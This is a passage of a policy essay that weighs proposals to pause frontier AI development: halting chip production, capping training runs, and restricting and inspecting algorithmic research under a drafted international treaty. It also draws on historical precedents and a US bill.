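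The model holds developers' compute fixed, but a production halt would freeze only the world's supply. Leading developers use only part of that supply and could rent or buy more. By January 2026, the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The largest data centre in mid-2025 had the equivalent of about 300,000, or one-fiftieth as much. The five large cloud companies alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

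Nobody could use all those chips for one training run, since their owners need them for other work and the buildings that house them are far apart. But if the leading developers got even five times as many chips, that would match more than a year of their normal growth. Developers could also train for longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites an estimate that longer runs accounted for about a third of past growth in training compute, while using more chips accounted for 40% and using better ones for 27%.

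The existing stock of chips would also last for years. For leading chips since 2017, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years. Developers stopped using these chips mainly because better ones had arrived, so during a production halt they would probably keep using them for longer, until too many broke down.

Knaan Harpaz accepts that existing chips might be enough to train a dangerous system, but gives three reasons to halt production anyway. A halt would limit the size of future runs, make it harder for smaller developers to catch up, and strengthen the hand of governments negotiating a wider agreement. The first reason is weaker than it looks while so many chips remain outside the leading laboratories, because developers could still acquire them for larger runs. It becomes much stronger if governments also cap the size of training runs, because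 a cap can limit how many existing chips a developer uses at once.

The timing problem in the AI Futures Model also applies to the stock of chips. If sales keep growing at the present rate, the total computing power of installed chips will be about two and a half times as large after a year's wait. Stopping also becomes more expensive. Knaan Harpaz cites estimates that AI investment supplied between 20% and 40% of American economic growth in 2025, and that seven technology companies that depend heavily on AI make up 34% of the value of the S&P 500. Harpaz argues that a halt now would cause a survivable recession, while a later halt might be politically impossible. One commenter doubts that the costs are clearly rising and adds that growing public concern about wages could make a halt more popular.

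### Who else would pay?

Data-centre chips also run weather forecasts, medical imaging and scientific simulations. Knaan Harpaz acknowledges that halting production would disrupt these uses, at a cost of trillions of dollars, but argues that the danger justifies it. Existing machines would keep running, so hospitals and weather services would at first lose only upgrades. As machines wore out, though, these users would have to compete for the remaining chips with AI companies, which could usually pay more. To protect them, a government would have to reserve some chips for their use or license a small amount of new production.

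Some other industries would gain from the halt. AI's demand for memory raised memory prices in 2025 for makers of smartphones, cars and games consoles, which buy from the same factories. If memory companies stopped making high-bandwidth memory, they could use some of that capacity for ordinary memory. The losses would fall mainly on chipmakers, cloud companies and their investors, who are also best placed to lobby against the halt.

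### Better algorithms on frozen hardware

Pausing hardware would not stop algorithmic research, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Researchers would keep finding ways to do more with existing chips, and critics expect this progress to create a software overhang that causes a jump in AI capabilities when new chips arrive.

Whether pausing hardware would prevent the overhang depends on the rules for training. A hardware pause on its own works like a cap on training runs at the current frontier size. It creates no software overhang, apart from methods that work only in larger runs. Its drawback is that capabilities keep rising through software progress, which would be faster if AI systems were already doing much of the research.

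If governments also cap training below the frontier, unused methods do accumulate, and the hardware pause can't prevent that. The table repeats the three-year example, in which software improves 3× a year, and adds a hardware pause that keeps the largest affordable training run at its old size.

| What the law forbids for three years | Jump with constant spending | Jump with potential training compute growing 4.1× a year | Jump with a hardware pause |
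|---|---|---|---|
| All training | 59-fold | About 1,860-fold | 27-fold |
| Runs above a tenth of the old maximum | 22-fold | About 690-fold | 10-fold |
| Runs above the old maximum | 2.2-fold | 69-fold | None |

A hardware pause removes the hardware part of the overhang and leaves the software part. Combined with a cap at the old maximum, it could in principle prevent the jump, but some jump would remain if developers had gathered more of the existing chips during the pause or had found methods that worked best in larger runs. The figures for the other two rows may be a little high, because researchers would find fewer new methods if their experiment compute stopped growing.

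A hardware pause would also end less abruptly than a training cap. A developer with idle or redirected chips can start a huge run the day a cap ends. Factories need time to restart after a production halt, and even in normal times a finished chip ships about 16 weeks after its logic dies are made. After a long halt, they would also need to rehire staff and rebuild their supply of parts. Knaan Harpaz replies to the overhang objection that governments can restore supply in steps. Even if the pause suddenly collapsed politically, the slow restart would delay new chips.

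The same delay gives governments some warning. If one country broke the agreement by reopening its chip factories, the others could see it and would have months to respond before the new chips made a difference. A country that broke a training cap, by contrast, could already have the chips it needed.

Halting chip production would not stop algorithms from improving on existing chips. Knaan Harpaz concedes that a halt would become irrelevant if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, or if models became dangerous by spending longer on each problem. There are signs of the second kind of progress. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference may come from better memory in newer chips, and a hardware pause would stop that improvement.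 But any gains from software would continue, and would let companies run more AI researchers on the same machines.

Supporters of a hardware pause reply that researchers would take longer to discover how to build a dangerous system on limited hardware than to copy one that already exists. Large runs show which methods are worth making more efficient, and without them researchers would have to guess. The evidence on scale-dependent methods partly supports this, since the Transformer's largest gains appeared only as runs grew. A hardware pause therefore has a better chance of lasting several years than the ordinary rate of software progress would suggest, but the chips already in use might still become enough to build a dangerous system.

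## Can algorithmic research itself be restricted and monitored?

Researchers could still find ways to get more out of existing chips during a hardware pause, or develop methods during a training cap for use after it ended. Some supporters of a pause therefore want to restrict algorithmic research too, which is much harder than restricting chips.

Algorithmic research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so inspectors might not be able to detect it by looking for the buildings and power supplies that a very large training run requires. They also cannot tell from the look of an office whether the people in it are working on a better training method or on unrelated software, such as a spam filter.

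Algorithmic results are also harder to contain than chips because they can be copied. A country that hides 1% of its chips can do only about 1% of its former computing in secret. But if a lab finds a way to halve the compute needed for training, everyone who learns the method can use it, and no government can take that knowledge back.

Algorithmic research leaves some traces. Few people have the skills to improve frontier models, and their employers and colleagues know roughly what they do. They also have to test many of their ideas in fairly large training runs.

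### A treaty that limits both training and research

The most detailed proposal for using those traces is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. Peter Barnett, who counted the 36 innovations described earlier, was one of the drafters. The drafters want to halt AI development before AI can automate it, and to resume only when researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

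| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Legal without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Legal if American and Chinese inspectors approve it |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Illegal |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Illegal |

The ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the usual 10^25 and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because they expect some algorithmic progress to continue despite the ban. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

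The separate limit on further training closes much of the loophole for reinforcement learning described at the start. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from using them, but governments can try to prevent large modifications.

Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares that many chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the law with a small unmonitored cluster would be slow.

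### Which research would become illegal?

The treaty would restrict new training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It would also restrict methods for training outside monitored facilities, better AI chip designs, and better ways to make AI chips. This goes further than the halt to chip production considered earlier, which would let chip designers keep working.

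An international technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if they let the body review it. Governments would have to prevent "banned" work, and could not allow anyone to fund, host, teach or publish it. The body's director could move the boundary for thirty days in an emergency, but both the United States and China would have to agree to a longer change.

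Research on particular applications would remain legal, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and task-specific robots. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits. The draft's definition of frontier training methods excludes prompting (finding better ways to instruct a finished model), but the body would watch for prompts that made old models much more capable.

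Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here because developers can improve AI with better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on compute alone leaves a way around it. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs, because an invention like the Transformer can deliver roughly two years of progress at once, whereas steady progress would give governments years of warning that a cap was losing its effect. Today's models are built with deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and a different approach might need so little compute that chip monitoring would miss it.

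The boundary would be hardest to draw around safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began partly as a way to align AI with what people want, but it also helped turn language models into useful chatbots. It would have fallen under both a ban on methods that make general-purpose models more useful and an exemption for everything described as safety research.

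### How inspectors would look for banned research

Scher and colleagues base their plan largely on how few people do the relevant work.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
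| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is an estimate. Six developers' papers and announcements credit about 2,700 contributors, and Scher and colleagues raised the total to account for companies that don't publish such lists.

Each country would create or appoint an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do frontier research. Whistleblowers could report violations confidentially, and countries would offer them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did this for Soviet nuclear scientists so that they wouldn't sell their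 skills to other countries.

Inspectors could also look for new methods in the training runs they approve. A developer planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP would have to hand over its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done illegal research.

This check would catch recent kinds of research better than older ones. Of the 36 innovations that Peter Barnett counted, 24 used at most 10^22 FLOP, so their inventors would never have needed an inspector's approval. Only one of those 24 dates from 2024. The other recent innovations might have required monitored runs, although a project could have used more than 10^22 FLOP in total without any single run exceeding that amount.

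Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concede that a few people working on a different approach to AI would be much harder to find. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites would need unanimous approval from the council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which makes the inspections less useful and means each country would depend heavily on its own intelligence agencies.

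Counting researchers becomes less useful when AI systems also do research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI development much just by being run. They warned that if that changed, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. A small group with good AI assistants may now be able to do work that used to take a large team, and inspectors are most likely to miss small groups.

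### Cheaper training widens the search

Without a research ban, better algorithms would steadily make the compute limits harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list algorithmic progress and better methods for spreading one training run across several sites among the main difficulties in checking that a country is keeping to an AI treaty. Together, these advances could force inspectors to watch fairly small data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips or fewer.

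Most of the tools that Scher and Thiergart examine apply to chips. Inspectors can count the chips, rerun part of a declared job to check that the result matches, or restrict the connections between chips so that a cluster can run models but not train them efficiently. None of these tools reveals what a theorist is working on. Interviews and whistleblower schemes can reveal that, and they need no new technology, whereas most of the chip-monitoring tools need years of development.

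If software makes training 3× more efficient each year, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks by two-thirds each year. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three years. By MIRI's estimate, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would fall to the capacity of a single home computer in about four years.

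| Software progress | Equivalent limit after three years | Time until it reaches one home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 13 months | 2.3 H100s | 6 to 8 years |
| 3× a year | 0.6 of an H100 | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 10× a year | 0.016 of an H100 | About 2 years |

The calculation assumes that 16 H100s is exactly the right limit today. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, so the limit probably includes some margin, which would give governments more time than the table suggests. But algorithmic progress of 3× a year would use up a tenfold margin in about two years.

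Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They want to restrict research partly so that such monitoring isn't needed.

### Free inquiry and police powers

Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Belrose warned in the 2023 debate that a global government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would make permanent tyranny much more likely. Barnett thought that only a global police state could enforce a moratorium for more than a few decades.

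The proposed research ban would need intrusive powers from the beginning. Officials would question scientists about their work and track their jobs, and teaching some techniques would be a crime. Scher and colleagues write that penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise a constitutional question that courts have never settled. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, before the Supreme Court could rule.

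Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict nuclear publications and conduct extensive surveillance, and that narrow legal definitions, shared international control and openness would limit abuse. They think the current course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could put one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

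That comparison supports their case against an unrestricted race more than their case for a research ban. Governments could also prevent the race, at least for some years, with a compute cap alone and much less surveillance of individuals. The ban is easier to justify as a way to avoid monitoring home computers later, but only if it works well. If it merely halved the pace of software progress, the time until the limit reached a home computer would double, from about four years to about eight. Governments would still have to decide what to do about home computers after monitoring researchers for those eight years.

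Whether a compute cap also needs a research ban depends largely on how long the pause has to last. For a pause of three to five years, governments could set a low cap and accept that algorithmic progress would weaken it somewhat. Over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, a cap without a research ban would almost certainly fail, and Matthew Barnett's objection to the powers needed would be strongest.

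### What would a ban add to a compute cap?

Even a partly effective ban on algorithmic research would reduce both progress during the pause and the overhang. Lowering the cap also reduces progress during the pause, but it increases the overhang.

If the largest runs now take 10^26 FLOP, the treaty's ceiling is a hundredth of the old maximum, and the whole 27-fold software gain in the three-year example would accumulate unused. Together with the 2.2-fold hardware gain, it would produce a 59-fold jump, as large as after a halt to all training. A research ban that halved the pace of software progress on a logarithmic scale would reduce the software gain to 5.2-fold and the jump to about 11-fold. Legal models would then match the old frontier after about eight years instead of four.

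The treaty also tries to keep the pause from ending suddenly. According to MIRI, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A country determined to leave might not cooperate, but the treaty would let the others impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack its AI facilities.

The ban's benefit depends on how fast software would improve without it. Scher and colleagues use the figure of 3× a year. At the slower rate Forethought calculates for constant compute, it would take about seven years before training runs at the treaty's ceiling matched the old frontier, even if research were unrestricted. If that rate is right, a government planning a five-year pause could reasonably decide that the ban's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

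Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence may matter less for recent estimates of progress. Companies probably compare their newest methods with those of a few months earlier, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In an invented example, methods that look three times as efficient after a year would still be 2.5 times as efficient if compute had stayed the same. If companies do measure progress this way, a compute cap alone would slow software progress less than Forethought's figures imply, and the case for restricting research would be stronger. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the point.

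### The opposite design in AI 2040

*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposal described earlier for a slowly rising capabilities ceiling, has the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Regulators would let training runs grow but try to slow algorithmic progress, so that larger runs, and not new methods, are the main source of progress. Training runs would grow 4.6× a year, from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035.

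Chips are harder to copy than ideas. A secret project with few chips falls steadily behind if AI improves mainly because companies use more chips, but if the improvement comes from a better algorithm, the project can use that algorithm as soon as its researchers learn about it.

Unlike the MIRI treaty, which relies on prohibition, Plan A would require companies to let every participating country see their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the main way governments would decide what to regulate. They would look at the research, discuss anything that worried them, and perhaps agree to ban it. Companies would also have less to gain from looking for discoveries, because they could not keep them to themselves.

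Openness could also speed research up. Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. When laboratories share their results, researchers repeat fewer failed experiments and can combine ideas from many places. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress only if the lost profits discouraged companies more than the shared results helped them. Its supporters have no historical example of innovation slowing because an industry had to publish everything.

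Forethought's more basic objection is that larger training runs would make new methods easier to notice. It cites estimates that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design rose from about 6-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP to 28-fold in runs of 10^17. The advantage therefore grew about 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, slightly less than the rate worked out earlier from newer figures. If it grew at the same rate over Plan A's millionfold increase in compute, a method that saved a third of the compute at 10^26 FLOP would be about 150 times as efficient as its rival at 10^32. Researchers might overlook the advantage at 10^26 FLOP or blame it on careless tuning, but they could not miss it at 10^32.

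Plan A offers a partial answer. Companies in the agreement that noticed a dangerous method would still need an international body's permission to use it, and inspectors would be watching their data centres. The plan also aims to steer companies towards methods that are hard for a secret project to exploit, including those that need enormous runs. A secret project whose runs were only 1.5% as large as the legal ones would get about a quarter of the benefit from a method that behaved like the Transformer.

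Plan A's answer works only while the agreement lasts. If the agreement collapsed, companies and governments would know which forbidden methods worked best at scale and would already have the chips to use them. If the MIRI treaty collapsed, they would be starting from smaller approved runs, fewer known methods and chip designs that had stopped improving. A collapse would therefore be more dangerous under Plan A, but people would have better AI in the meantime, including for safety research.

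### What earlier restrictions achieved

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own research. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Their colleagues largely complied. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, scientists replaced the pause with guidelines that matched safety precautions to the risk of each experiment, but continued to rule out the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

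Asilomar shows that researchers may accept a short, specific ban. The biologists gave up certain experiments for several months but could continue the rest of their work. The MIRI treaty would stop the main line of research in a large industry, possibly for decades, and some of the people affected would lose very valuable careers. The biologists' later rules resemble the treaty's "controlled" class more than its bans.

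The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how badly a treaty can fail when a government wants to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans developing or stockpiling such weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

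The convention had no system of inspections, so we can't conclude from its failure that inspections are useless. The case shows that a state can hide a research programme whose staff is several times larger than the technical staff of today's leading AI companies, and that insiders may be the best source of information about it. This supports the treaty's emphasis on whistleblowers and asylum, but the case also suggests that insiders might take more than a decade to come forward, which would be far too slow if a secret project could build superintelligence in a few years.

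Scher and colleagues think governments would have less reason to cheat on an AI treaty because a superintelligence that nobody could control would also threaten the country that built it. This applies only to governments that believe the danger is real. A government that expected to control the system would see a large advantage in building it first.

Cryptography is a closer comparison because its results are also mathematics and software. The United States used arms export rules to restrict the spread of cryptographic methods until 1996, and over the decades its agencies issued hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about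 weaknesses their AI systems had found.

The companies announced no pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

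The government could easily make the request because it already knew who had done the work. A general ban on algorithmic research would also have to reach researchers who have told nobody about their work. But the episode suggests that as long as the most advanced research depends on a few companies' models, governments can influence much of it by talking to those companies, without having to find every researcher.

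### The bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

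These measures target systems and their development, so they would restrict algorithmic research only as far as the law treated it as part of developing advanced AI. If the law defined development narrowly, researchers could continue with theory and small experiments, and the bill would leave much the same software overhang as a training cap. A broad definition would raise the same problems of detection and free inquiry as the MIRI treaty, though within one country.

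In November, Casar made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would restrict the part of algorithmic research that is speeding up most, without restricting human researchers. Inspectors could look for violations where there are many chips, since running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of them. They would still have to tell AI research apart from ordinary programming on the same machines. Scher and colleagues expect checking what a finished model is doing to be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.
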